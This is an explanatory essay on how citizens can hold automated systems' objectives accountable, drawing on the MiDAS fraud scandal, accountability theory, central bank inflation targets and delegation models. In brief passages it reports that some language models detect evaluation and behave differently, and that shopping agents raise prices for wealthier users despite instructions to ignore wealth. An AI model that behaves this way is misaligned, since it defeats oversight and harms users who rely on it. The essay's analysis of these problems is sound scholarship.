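# Democratic accountability for AI objectives when citizens do not understand the systems

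## What an automated system's objective is, and what it takes to answer for it

Democratic accountability for AI objectives is the control that citizens and their representatives have over the goals of automated systems. Public agencies use such systems to flag suspicious benefit claims, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and forecast where crimes will happen. Companies use them to order news feeds, remove abusive posts and answer questions. In each case, somebody chose the goal. Most people affected by these systems could not explain how they work, and probably neither could most of the legislators who might regulate them. Voters have long been in the same position with reactor safety and drug approval, which democracies do govern, but the goal of an automated system can itself be hard to find.

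In 2013 Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraudulent unemployment claims, as part of a deliberate policy of austerity. Within a few years it had falsely accused 40,000 residents of fraud. Until the pandemic, the benefits agency employed 12 people to resolve fraud allegations. The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes MiDAS as a policy that was easier to carry out because it was hidden in a cost function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts when a program learns from data. Frontline officials and the public never see that formula.

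### Where the objective sits

A system's objective is what its builders mean it to achieve, and it usually has several parts. One is the target, the quantity that the system predicts or maximises. The target is almost always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about. For example, an agency that wants to detect fraud may only have records of which claims an investigator marked as fraudulent, or of which claims have a mismatch between the worker's dates and the employer's. A system built on mismatched dates will also flag some honest mistakes.

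Weights determine how much each consideration counts. American courts use risk scores at bail hearings, and a single score may combine the chances of violent crime, nonviolent crime and flight. Someone had to decide how much a likely missed hearing should count relative to a likely assault. Different kinds of error are weighted too. A school district could ask for a hiring tool that recommends very few bad teachers, and accept that the tool will reject many candidates who would have done well.

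The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Lowering it makes the system catch more of the cases it is meant to find, but also flag more people who did nothing wrong. Constraints, such as a ban on using ethnicity, a weekly cap on investigations, or a rule that a person must sign every refusal, limit how the system may pursue its target. When Google adjusts its search ranking to keep racist associations out of the results, it adds such a constraint and also changes what counts as a good result.

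Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also have a written set of rules. The developer describes in ordinary prose how the model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse, and trains the model to follow the text. A lay reader can understand such a document far more easily than a cost function, but the trained model may not behave as it describes.

Snyder's view of the public good showed as much in the staffing of the agency as in the software's threshold for denials. Some claimants reported calling the state office more than a thousand times a day without getting through. The same code can produce a wrong flag that a caseworker clears in an afternoon or one that stands for a year, depending on the staffing.

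### Who makes each choice

A legislature, an agency and usually a vendor stand between a voter and a flagged claim. Voters choose representatives on many issues at once. The legislature typically orders the agency to pay eligible people and prevent fraud, without specifying an acceptable error rate. The agency chooses the target, buys the system and decides how many staff will check its output. The vendor's engineers choose the training data and the cost function, and may supply a default threshold for flagging claims that nobody at the agency revisits. Caseworkers see the resulting score. So the person who sets the number that matters most to a claimant may be several steps removed from any elected official.

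Political scientists and economists describe each step as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. The agent has discretion over the choices the principal leaves open. Automated systems involve a chain of these relations, and some of the discretion passes out of public hands without anyone deciding that it should. According to the Knight Institute essay, even the officials who run a system may not know precisely what goals its designers built into it, and they cannot always correct it when it departs from its official purpose. The chain is shorter for a company's own product, where managers and engineers choose the objective and the public can influence it through law, custom or protest.

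### A trade that a lay person can judge

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 500 | 150 |
| Frauds caught | 150 | 90 |
| Frauds missed | 50 | 110 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 350 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 40% |

Setting A catches 60 more frauds than B but also investigates 290 more honest claimants, or about 4.8 for each extra fraud. If catching a fraud is worth *V* and investigating an honest person does harm *C*, then A is better when 60*V* > 290*C*, or when *V* is more than about 4.8 times *C*. An agency that preferred A could truthfully quote A's lower overall ratio of 350 honest claimants to 150 frauds, or about 2.3 to 1, but the choice between A and B depends on the ratio for the extra cases, 4.8 to 1.

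Whether 4.8 is too many depends on what an investigation involves. Many people would accept that number if an investigation meant a phone call, but fewer would if the agency stopped payment for three months while a handful of staff worked through the queue. A citizen can weigh this without knowing whether the model is a simple regression or a neural network. Choosing between A and B requires knowing what the system is for and what it does to people, but not operational understanding, which is knowledge of how the system turns inputs into outputs.

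An agency finds fraud mostly by investigating, so it can count the 150 frauds it caught but cannot directly count the 50 it missed unless it also investigates a random sample of the claims that the system let through. The options in the table also depend on the model. A better model might catch the same 150 frauds with only 250 flags, but the table doesn't show whether such a model is feasible. These gaps are a problem for the idea that citizens can choose the goals and leave the means to experts.

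Understanding how a system works does not guarantee knowing its effects. Twitter used a machine-learning tool to find and block hate speech, and it was far more likely to flag the posts of Black users than those of white users. An engineer could know all of the tool's code and still fail to foresee that. The tradeoff also isn't visible in any single case. A claimant under investigation knows of one mistake, and somebody has to count across all 10,000 to find the 4.8.

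### Answering for the choice

Choosing A or B beforehand sets an objective. People may successfully contest that choice afterwards without changing the objective. A due process challenge to MiDAS succeeded in court, for example, but it hardly addressed many people's objection to the system, which was the policy of shrinking the welfare state.

Contesting falls under accountability, a word that people use for almost any virtue in government. Writers on AI often borrow a narrow definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. It need not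 be the actor's principal. For example, a court can hear a claimant's case against a benefits agency without having delegated anything to that agency.

The actor first tells the forum what it did, the two then debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and the forum passes judgment. The actor must face possible consequences, though the forum need not impose any. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind, since many of them win redress even though they cannot punish anyone. Bad publicity and vetoes both count as consequences.

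On this definition, publishing a system's source code is not accountability, because publication alone does not make the agency answer to a forum. Public consultation about a threshold is not accountability either, because it gathers preferences for a decision that has yet to be made, whereas accountability examines past conduct. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who expect hard questions next year will choose more carefully this year. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and adds a last step, updating the system. That step matters here because a forum can question, judge and even fine an agency without the threshold changing.

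Lay ignorance harms some of these stages much more than others. At the information stage, the danger is that the forum asks a poor question. If it asks only how accurate the system is, the agency can reply that setting A classifies 96% of claims correctly, even though a system that flagged nobody would score 98%. Ignorance does the most harm at the debate stage, because a forum without expertise cannot challenge an agency's claim that no lower error rate is technically possible. Kun observes that work on accountable AI usually covers the request for information and the response but often leaves out debate. At the judgment stage, a forum can still assess the system's effects, but it has more trouble when its judgment depends on a technical excuse. Imposing consequences requires the least understanding. A legislature can cut a budget or withdraw a system without knowing how it works, and the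 usual obstacle is that it lacks power over whoever runs the system.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, even though the court could not verify its proprietary method. The court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability for such sentencing tools as "strained" because trade secrecy blocks the information and neither the developer nor the court system has to justify errors before any structured forum. The remedy is fairly clear, because a reviewer with statistical training could understand COMPAS if the company disclosed how it works.

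Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use machine learning as "strong". Its reviewers assess the evidence before a device is sold, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can pull a device from the market. Few patients could follow the evidence, but they don't have to, because the agency employs people who can. The most capable language models are harder to assess. Some can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so disclosing a model's internals and training records does not establish what it will do in use. These are one analyst's ratings of six arrangements, and Rost grants that the worst cases may be weak more because of poor institutional design than because the technology is difficult.

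### How much the public and legislators know

Surveys of AI knowledge either test what people know or ask what they think they know. The tests show poor understanding of how the systems work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults factual questions about chatbots, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed the answers. About 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 28% knew that a chatbot composes a reply by predicting which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. In a YouGov survey in April 2026, 34% of Americans and 41% of daily users correctly identified the term "LLM", short for large language model.

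Mishra's analysis also found that only 51% knew that chatbots can make things up. This figure is the more worrying one for democratic control because it concerns knowledge of a system's effects, which the benefits example showed citizens need.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are higher. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed about 30,700 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. Among those aged 16 to 19, 84% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over. People also had opinions about AI's effects and the rules for it, regardless of how much they knew about how it works. 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate, and 78% agreed that legislation was needed to make the development of AI systems more transparent.

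The age figures are self-ratings, which are a poor measure of knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which people took a test and rated themselves, and found a correlation of .055 between the two (confidence interval −.047 to .156). In one of the three, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), the test scores of 514 adults correlated .58 with another test and .04 with self-ratings. All three studies come from a single research programme with German-speaking participants, so the exact figure may not hold for other groups. Still, the young Britons may have rated themselves higher only because they are more confident.

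No comparable test of legislators' AI knowledge seems to exist, and the substitutes are weak. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (Shields and Agbo Eje, 2026) reports that very few state legislators have a background in AI technology. The IPU, the world organisation of parliaments, reports that 59% of the members and staff who answered a survey at Zambia's National Assembly said they understood the ethical considerations around AI, and 47% the privacy concerns, but these figures are also self-reported.

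Journalists have mostly asked whether politicians use AI. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never or rarely do. Senators have limited opportunity to learn by trying AI because the Senate bars them from all but the most basic tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). In Ohio, however, most of the 40 legislators who answered a March 2026 poll used AI in their work, and 38% were undecided on whether government should use it more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Use is a poor guide to understanding, given how regular users performed in the American test. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law, told critics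 that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. He has a point, provided that legislators get reliable information about AI's effects from someone else.

The closest thing to a real test is *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, which compared what legislators and members of the public knew about the fiscal impact of policy proposals. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and overall they performed much like the public. Their beliefs became more accurate after they received expert analysis of the proposals.

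## Citizens choose the goals, experts choose the means

Expert analysis made legislators' beliefs about policy more accurate, which suggests a way to divide the work of governing what most people do not understand. Citizens decide what they want, and experts work out how to get it. With benefit fraud, for example, the public would decide how many honest claimants it is willing to investigate for each extra fraud caught, and statisticians would build the best system they could within that limit. This is democratic control only if citizens can state a goal without settling the technical details and can tell afterwards whether the experts pursued it.

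### Christiano's division of labour

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) looks for a political role that would keep citizens in control without taking the time they need for jobs and families. His answer is that they should choose society's aims. If everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues those aims, citizens are in control even if they could not have designed any of the policies.

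Citizens must set fairly definite aims, including how much of one aim they would give up for another and what limits officials must respect in pursuing them. "Pay eligible people and prevent fraud" is incomplete because it leaves open how many delayed payments citizens would accept to prevent one fraud. Few people will work out such trade-offs alone. As Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Christiano expects parties and civic groups to assemble packages of aims, let citizens choose among them, and revise them as people's values change.

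Christiano gives citizens the job of choosing society's goals partly because they have practice at it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy*, he writes that choosing the right means takes an immense amount of social science, whereas people think about what they value every day. He also argues that there is no publicly accepted class of experts on values. Some people may be wiser about what a society should aim at, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about who is wise. Giving extra power to the people one group considers wise would publicly rank that group's interests above everyone else's. Designers of automated systems also lack such experts. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note that no established science determines which goal a system should optimise for.

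It is less clear why the experts would do as they are told. Christiano calls this a "huge principal/agent problem" and accepts that his view fails without an institutional answer. He relies on four mechanisms. The first is solidarity, which means that citizens can turn to experts in a party, union or association that shares their aims. The second is competition, which gives experts on rival sides a reason to expose each other's mistakes. The third is sanctions, through which careless or dishonest experts lose money, office or reputation. The fourth is overlapping knowledge, which means that each listener needs to understand little more than the explanation they are given. An economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a politician's staff or a well-informed journalist, who explains the gist to the public.

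Christiano at first thought it was enough for these mechanisms to work, whether or not citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that democracy would be unattractive if citizens chose the aims but had no idea whether anyone pursued them. He now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence in the system and some way to respond when they lose it. He thinks they can get that confidence with little effort, because the same mechanisms warn citizens when something is wrong. A voter who cannot follow climate science can still notice that nearly all climate scientists reject a party's claims about it. But outside experts can only provide such warnings if they can examine the system. Trade secrecy kept them from examining COMPAS, and a state benefits agency may have no rival experts watching it.

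### Rule by people who know more

Some thinkers would let experts choose the goals as well. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and examined it in a book on nuclear weapons, a subject so complex and dangerous that the case for guardians looks unusually strong. In his account, guardians would need to know what the public good is, know how to achieve it, and have the will to pursue it.

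In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), Dahl rejects the idea that citizens can choose the goals and leave the means to experts, because policy judgments always take both moral understanding and technical knowledge, and technical training supplies only the technical knowledge. An engineer can estimate how often a missile warning system will raise a false alarm, but engineering cannot settle how much risk of accidental war is worth accepting for a faster response. Dahl also doubts that an elite who knew what was right would do it without popular control, and he holds that only the people can decide who belongs to such an elite. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. That is surely true, but it does not provide a way to choose those people that everyone else would accept.

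Dahl's argument is also a problem for Christiano, because if every policy judgment is partly moral, experts who choose the means are making moral choices. Dahl's solution was for the public to keep the final say, much as a patient can follow a doctor's advice and still refuse an operation.

Jason Brennan, the philosopher who wrote *Against Democracy*, favours epistocracy, in which politically knowledgeable citizens have more power than others. He argues that because voters impose their choices on everybody, everybody is entitled to competent voters, just as a defendant is entitled to a competent jury. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the port and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can see whether the yacht has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, but voters may struggle to judge whether a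 party has served their goals well. If they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles in four years, the party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible recession. To find out, voters would need the social science they lack, or a talent for picking reliable experts. Brennan thinks voters with that talent would hardly need Christiano's scheme.

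In economic policy, it is hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck, because nobody can rerun the same four years with a different policy. It is easier with software. If wrongful accusations double after an agency changes its fraud threshold, an auditor can run the old threshold on the same claims and count how many honest people it would have flagged. Fraudsters may have changed their behaviour in response to the new threshold, but the comparison can still show whether the decision was to blame much better than an unemployment figure can.

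Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims. He argues that bias and partisanship distort people's values as well as their factual beliefs, and that many students in large introductory courses cannot grasp basic political philosophy even with a grade at stake. But failing an exam on theories of justice is weak evidence about whether someone can compare a three-month stop in benefits with a missed case of fraud. Epistocracy also needs better-informed rulers, and legislators, an obvious source, did about as badly as the public on fiscal policy.

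### Goals that depend on means

Brennan's objection that ends and means are entangled is harder to answer. Parties campaign on aims such as protecting the environment or growing the economy, and nobody can sensibly choose between these aims without some idea of how much a given protection would reduce growth. So citizens need to know something about means before they can choose ends.

Values also enter choices that look technical. For example, an energy cooperative might use software to schedule when its members charge their electric cars. One method makes the most of the solar power but gives drivers little say over timing, while a less efficient method lets them choose their hours. An engineer who picks the efficient method has decided that the extra solar power matters more than the drivers' convenience. Similarly, an agency that uses mismatched dates as a proxy for fraud has decided to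 treat some people who made careless mistakes as suspects.

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that governments can use choices like these to make significant political decisions without announcing them, while the experts say they are merely serving an elected government's purposes. For example, a model that scores families for risk may mark whole types of family as dangerous. It may also weaken the case for spending more on support services by framing the problem as one of finding risky families.

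People may also not know what they want until they see what they would have to give up for it. The Bank of Canada met groups of residents in 11 cities in 2025. According to its report *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*, published in June 2026, participants did not want prices to rise further, but they also saw higher interest rates, the Bank's main tool against inflation, as another strain on their budgets. The Bank then explained that when a supply disruption pushes prices up, it can raise rates to bring inflation down or keep them lower to support the economy. Participants said they would tolerate inflation slightly above the 2% target if businesses kept running and people stayed employed. The report gives no counts, and the Bank chose how to describe the options, so the findings don't measure public opinion. But they do suggest that people who know little economics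 can make such a choice once somebody shows them the trade-off.

The best reply to the entanglement objection is to accept that goals and means can't be cleanly separated but keep the division of labour. Experts work out which options are feasible and how each would affect people. The public or its representatives choose, and they revisit the choice when the results come in. One test of whether a technical decision belongs to the public is whether two equally competent experts with different values would make it differently. Two statisticians who disagree about welfare should still agree on how to estimate an error rate, but they may disagree about whether an agency should use a setting that catches more fraud or one that investigates fewer honest people, so that choice belongs to the public. American transplant officials have gone further and sought public views on the weights in a score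 that ranks patients for organs.

This reply gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of options, because a large system contains far more value judgments than the public has time for and somebody has to select the important ones. Ivanković raises the problem of framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same options are worded differently. Setting A sounds tolerable if people are told that it investigates 3.6% of honest claimants, and terrible if they are told that 70% of the people it flags are honest, though both figures are correct. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recommends that public bodies hear from competing experts, since a single group of experts could capture them. Experts who opposed setting A would at least make sure that these bodies heard the 70% figure.

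### Central banks

Democracies have tried this division of labour with inflation for more than thirty years. A central bank sets short-term interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which reduces spending and, after a year or two, inflation. Few voters could choose the right rate, but most have a view about rising prices.

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between a central bank's goal independence, the freedom to choose a target such as 2% inflation, and its instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach the target, mainly by setting interest rates. They recommended giving central banks only instrument independence. Elected politicians would then answer for the goal, but they could not cut rates to create a boom just before an election. The magazine The Market for Ideas calls this kind of arrangement means-based technocracy,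 as opposed to ends-based technocracy, in which experts also choose society's objectives.

The boundary between goals and means is not always clear. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but left it to define stable prices, which it did in 2012 as 2% inflation.

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 separated goals from means more sharply. It gave the central bank a single goal, price stability, and required the finance minister and the bank's governor to sign a public agreement with a numerical target. The first target was inflation of 0–2%. The governor alone was responsible for interest rates, and the government could remove a governor who performed badly against the agreement. To give the bank a different goal temporarily, ministers had to issue a public order. Voters could therefore find out what the target was, who had agreed to it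 and whether the bank had met it. When inflation rose above 2% in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and in 1996 a new coalition government widened the target to 0–3%.

Canada's government and central bank review their agreement on the inflation target every five years. In 2021 they kept the 2% target but formally allowed the Bank to overshoot it moderately to support employment, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada renews 2% inflation target* (2021). Before the renewal, the Bank consulted the public online through Let's Talk Inflation and compared its approach with several alternatives, including a dual mandate for inflation and employment.

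The 2026 review was narrower. More than a year before the decision, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said the review would not consider the 2% target, as CP24 reported in *Bank of Canada governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025). The review instead examined how to respond to supply disruptions, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing affects prices, according to the Bank's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework*. In November 2026 the government and the Bank agreed to keep the target, at the midpoint of a 1–3% range, until the end of 2031.

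The goal was formally a joint decision, but the agent had announced in advance that its most important number, the 2% target, was not open for discussion. The outcome might well have been the same otherwise. The organisations that the Bank consulted strongly supported 2%, and many feared that raising the target after a period of high inflation would destroy the Bank's credibility. Still, a principal that renews whatever its agent proposes has less control than the legal arrangement suggests.

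The Bank also decides part of the trade-off between inflation and jobs. A Bank of Canada official explained in a March 2026 speech, *Canada's monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs*, that the agreement leaves some flexibility over how long inflation may take to return to target. A slower return means more inflation but usually fewer lost jobs. Residents of the 11 cities had a view on this choice. Organised groups disagreed about it. Labour groups asked for a dual mandate, while others wanted less emphasis on employment than in 2021. The new agreement keeps the flexibility, and the Bank decides how to use it.

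### What the public can see

Few people know their central bank's inflation target. In surveys by the economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and their colleagues, fewer than one in five American households and company managers could name the Federal Reserve's 2% target. This harms accountability less than it seems to, because shoppers notice when prices jump, and journalists and opposition politicians know the target, much as Christiano's chain of overlapping knowledge would predict.

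Distrust of the measure is a bigger problem. Many participants in the Canadian consultation said the consumer price index, the official measure of the cost of a typical basket of goods, did not match the prices they saw in shops, which also lowered their trust in the Bank. Indigenous participants pointed out that their communities buy a different basket, with much higher transport costs. Most people found "core" inflation, which the Bank uses to see past temporary swings, hard to grasp even after several explanations, and they objected to leaving out food and energy. Even economists who follow the Bank closely were unsure which of its core measures mattered most at different times.

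Experts told the Bank that people also confuse inflation with the level of prices. If prices rise 8% in one year and 2% in the next, inflation is back on target and the central bank has met its goal, but shoppers still pay about 10% more than they did at the start. People may be misunderstanding inflation, but they may also want something other than what the government asked the Bank to deliver. The joint statement by the government and the Bank of Canada (2026) gives the purpose of monetary policy as Canadians' economic and financial well-being, with low, stable and predictable inflation as the best way to promote it. Inflation is therefore a proxy for well-being, and many of the people at the Bank's meetings cared more about what they could afford.

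### After the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Canadian inflation reached 8.1% in 2022, about four times the target, and returned to 2% in the summer of 2024 without a recession. Carolyn Rogers, the Bank of Canada's senior deputy governor, explained that its models had underestimated how much supply disruptions would raise prices, according to CCentral's *Bank of Canada rethinking inflation framework amid persistent shocks*. Governor Tiff Macklem acknowledged that people "feel ripped off" because many prices stayed high, and said this erodes trust in the economic system, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Bank of Canada reviews pandemic policies amid economic uncertainty*.

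The Bank's leaders also answer questions in parliament. In May 2026 they told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance (2026) that inflation should reach about 3% in April and return to target by early 2027, assuming oil prices moved as markets expected. A politician with no training in economics can check that forecast. By September inflation was 3.1%, and in late October the Bank raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026).

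The consequences were milder than the explanations might suggest. Pierre Poilievre promised to fire Macklem during his successful 2022 campaign to lead Canada's Conservatives, but his party lost the 2025 election and Macklem was still governor when the mandate came up for renewal. In 2023, Australia's government did not reappoint its central bank governor, Philip Lowe, who had told the public in 2021 that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024. Also in 2023, a newly elected government in New Zealand removed the employment goal that an earlier government had given the central bank, leaving price stability as its only economic objective.

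Voters could not tell how much of the inflation was the central banks' fault and how much came from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. They would have the same problem judging Brennan's Full Employment Party on unemployment. But voters could see within months that the banks had missed their inflation targets, and they knew which officials had to explain why.

### Which AI systems could work this way

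A central bank can answer to people who do not understand it because it has few goals. A miss is obvious when there is one main target, whereas an agency with ten goals can usually point to one it met. Lay people must also be able to check the result, preferably using figures from someone other than the agent. Statistics Canada calculates the price index, so the Bank of Canada cannot improve its record by redefining inflation. The result has to arrive before the public next chooses the goal, and while the person responsible is still in office. A lag of one or two years fits within a five-year agreement. A named person also has to answer for the result, because otherwise a minister, an agency and a contractor can each blame the others.

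Automated systems vary a great deal on these conditions.

| System | Few goals? | Can lay people check the result? | Short delay? | Named official? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation targeting | Yes | Mostly, though many distrust the index | One to two years | Yes |
| Flagging benefit fraud | Yes | Yes, if someone independent counts the errors | Months | Seldom, but a law could name one |
| Bail risk score | Several, combined in one score | Partly | Months to years | Seldom; judges, courts and vendors share the decision |
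| News feed | Many | Hardly | Varies by effect | A company executive, whom voters cannot remove |
| General-purpose chatbot | Very many | Only for particular uses | Often longer than a model stays current | A company executive, whom voters cannot remove |

Fraud detection comes closest to meeting these conditions. Michigan's MiDAS met almost none of them in practice, but most of the missing ones were institutional. A legislature could require the head of the benefits agency to sign a public limit on how many honest claimants the system may investigate for each fraud it catches. An auditor could check a random sample of cases every quarter, and legislators could reconsider the limit with each budget. The auditor would have to be independent, because an agency that decides what counts as an honest mistake can meet almost any limit by reclassifying its errors. Under such a rule, Michigan's legislators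 would probably have learned of the problem within months, without having to understand the software.

Bail scores are harder to evaluate because detention hides part of the result. If a judge detains a defendant whom the system rated as dangerous, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The public can count crimes by released defendants, but it cannot directly count the defendants whom judges detained needlessly. This pushes officials towards caution, since only mistaken releases will end up in the newspapers.

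The goal of a news feed is hard to express as a number. A company can measure clicks and viewing time precisely, but people also want a feed to inform them, keep them in touch with friends and not make them miserable. They disagree about how much each of these matters, and none of them has a standard measure. If a legislature set a target for one measurable proxy, the company could meet it and let everything else get worse.

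This division of labor fits general-purpose chatbots worst. The same chatbot may help with homework, draft contracts and talk to lonely people, and each use involves its own trade-offs. Developers also replace their models so often that schoolchildren may be using a new one before researchers have measured how the old one affected them. A legislature can still set a goal for a single use. For example, it could limit how often a benefits office's chatbot may misstate the eligibility rules, have an auditor test the chatbot with real claimants' questions, and hold the head of the office responsible for the results.

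## When it pays to delegate to someone who knows more

A legislature that sets a goal for a benefits office must also decide how many choices to leave to the people or software pursuing that goal. Economists and political scientists use a simple model to work out when an agent's extra knowledge is worth the risk that the agent will pursue a different goal.

### The basic model

Suppose a legislature wants its benefits agency to lower the fraud threshold until catching one more fraud would mean investigating 10 honest claimants. The right threshold depends on how much fraud there is this year, which the agency can see and the legislature cannot.

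Let *x* = *p* + *e* be the gap between the actual result and the one the legislature wants, where *p* is the policy and *e* is a shock with mean 0 and variance *s*². The legislature wants *x* to be 0 and the agency wants it to be *b*, so an agency with *b* = 2 would investigate 12 honest claimants to catch the last fraud. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *x* and its ideal, so doubling the miss quadruples the loss.

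If the legislature writes the threshold into law, the best it can do is set *p* = 0. The result then equals the shock, and the expected loss is *s*². If it delegates, the agency sees the shock and chooses *p* = *b* − *e*. The result is always exactly *b*, and the legislature loses *b*². The legislature therefore does better by delegating when the agency's bias is smaller than the typical shock. With *s* = 3, its expected loss from deciding uninformed is 9. Its loss from delegating is 4 if *b* is 2, but 16 if *b* is 4.

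The legislature can decide whether to delegate without learning how the agency estimates fraud. It needs a rough idea of how much it doesn't know and how far the agency's aims differ from its own.

### When the agent's aims are uncertain

Now suppose the legislature isn't sure what the agent wants, and thinks the agent's bias has mean *m* and variance *t*². The average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected loss from delegating is now *m*² + *t*². With *m* = 2 and *t* = 2.5, that is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, which is more than the expected loss of 9 from deciding uninformed. Uncertainty about the agent's aims therefore makes it better for the legislature to decide for itself, even though this agent is no more biased on average than the one that was worth delegating to before.

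The reversal also occurs if losses rise in proportion to the miss, without the extra weight that squaring gives to large misses. If both the shock and the bias followed bell curves, the average loss would be about 2.4 from deciding uninformed, 2 from delegating with a known bias of 2, and about 2.6 from delegating with the uncertain one. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this field depend on risk aversion, while surprisingly many depend on the assumption that the principal is equally uncertain about every policy. A legislature may know quite well what the current threshold does but have little idea what a much lower one would do. In that case, an expert is worth less for small adjustments than for big changes.

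Systems that learn from data often put their principals in the uncertain position. A legislature can judge an official by their career, party and public statements, but nobody can determine a trained model's aims by reading its code. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines AI agents that recommend purchases, without assuming that the agents have intentions. It treats each agent as a function from inputs to outputs and checks whether the recommended prices rise with the user's apparent wealth. They can rise even when the user has explicitly asked the agent to ignore wealth. An instruction is therefore weak evidence about *b*, and somebody has to measure what the system does.

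Measurement helps by reducing *t*. In the example, delegation becomes worthwhile once *t* falls below about 2.2, even if the average bias stays at 2. But test results apply only to the kinds of cases in the test. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds "reach uncertainty," which arises when an agent's abilities change the problems it faces. For example, a chatbot that could only answer questions about benefits might start handling appeals once it could file documents, and its record on questions would be weak evidence of how it handles appeals.

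### Choosing an ally

The model suggests picking the agent whose aims are closest to the principal's, which is called the ally principle. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) explains that this rule holds in the standard models when the agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims. If they also differ in knowledge, an ally can be a bad choice. An ally with a bias of only 1 who cannot see the shock would give the legislature a loss of 1 + 9 = 10, more than if it decided for itself. Uncertainty about an agent's aims also adds to the loss, which is 4 for an official with a known bias of 2 but 6.25 for software whose bias averages zero with a *t* of 2.5.

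Jo also objects to treating an agency as if it had a single aim. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes the initial choice and a boss can override it, though overriding has a downside for the boss. Suppose the staff would investigate 16 honest claimants to catch the last fraud, and the boss finds overriding them worthwhile only if their choice is more than 3 away from the boss's own ideal. If the boss and the legislature both want 10, the staff will choose 13, because they know the boss won't override that. If the boss wants 7, the staff will choose 10, which is what the legislature wants. The legislature therefore does better by appointing a boss who disagrees with it in the opposite direction from the staff.

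If the staff want 12, every boss whose ideal lies between 9 and 15 will leave the staff's choice alone, so replacing the boss may change nothing. Similarly, a new agency head may keep a vendor's default threshold they would not have chosen if changing it takes a new contract and months of testing.

### Limiting discretion

A principal can also delegate within limits. Suppose the right policy for the principal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent knows what it is but always wants 0.1 more, and loss is the squared distance from the right policy. A principal who knows nothing would choose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.083. Full delegation reduces the loss to 0.01. Capping the agent's choice at 0.9 reduces it further, to about 0.0087, because the agent overshoots less when the right policy is high. But a cap of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.046, because the agent can't go higher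 even when the right policy is well above 0.5.

To choose a good cap, the principal has to know which circumstances are common. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the rule that minimises the principal's largest possible regret when the principal doesn't know this. The resulting rule, which is partly random, lets the agent keep a default or choose from a range of higher actions, but not anything in between. A benefits agency could then keep the statutory threshold or switch to a much stricter one during a wave of fraud, but it couldn't make the ordinary threshold slightly stricter every year.

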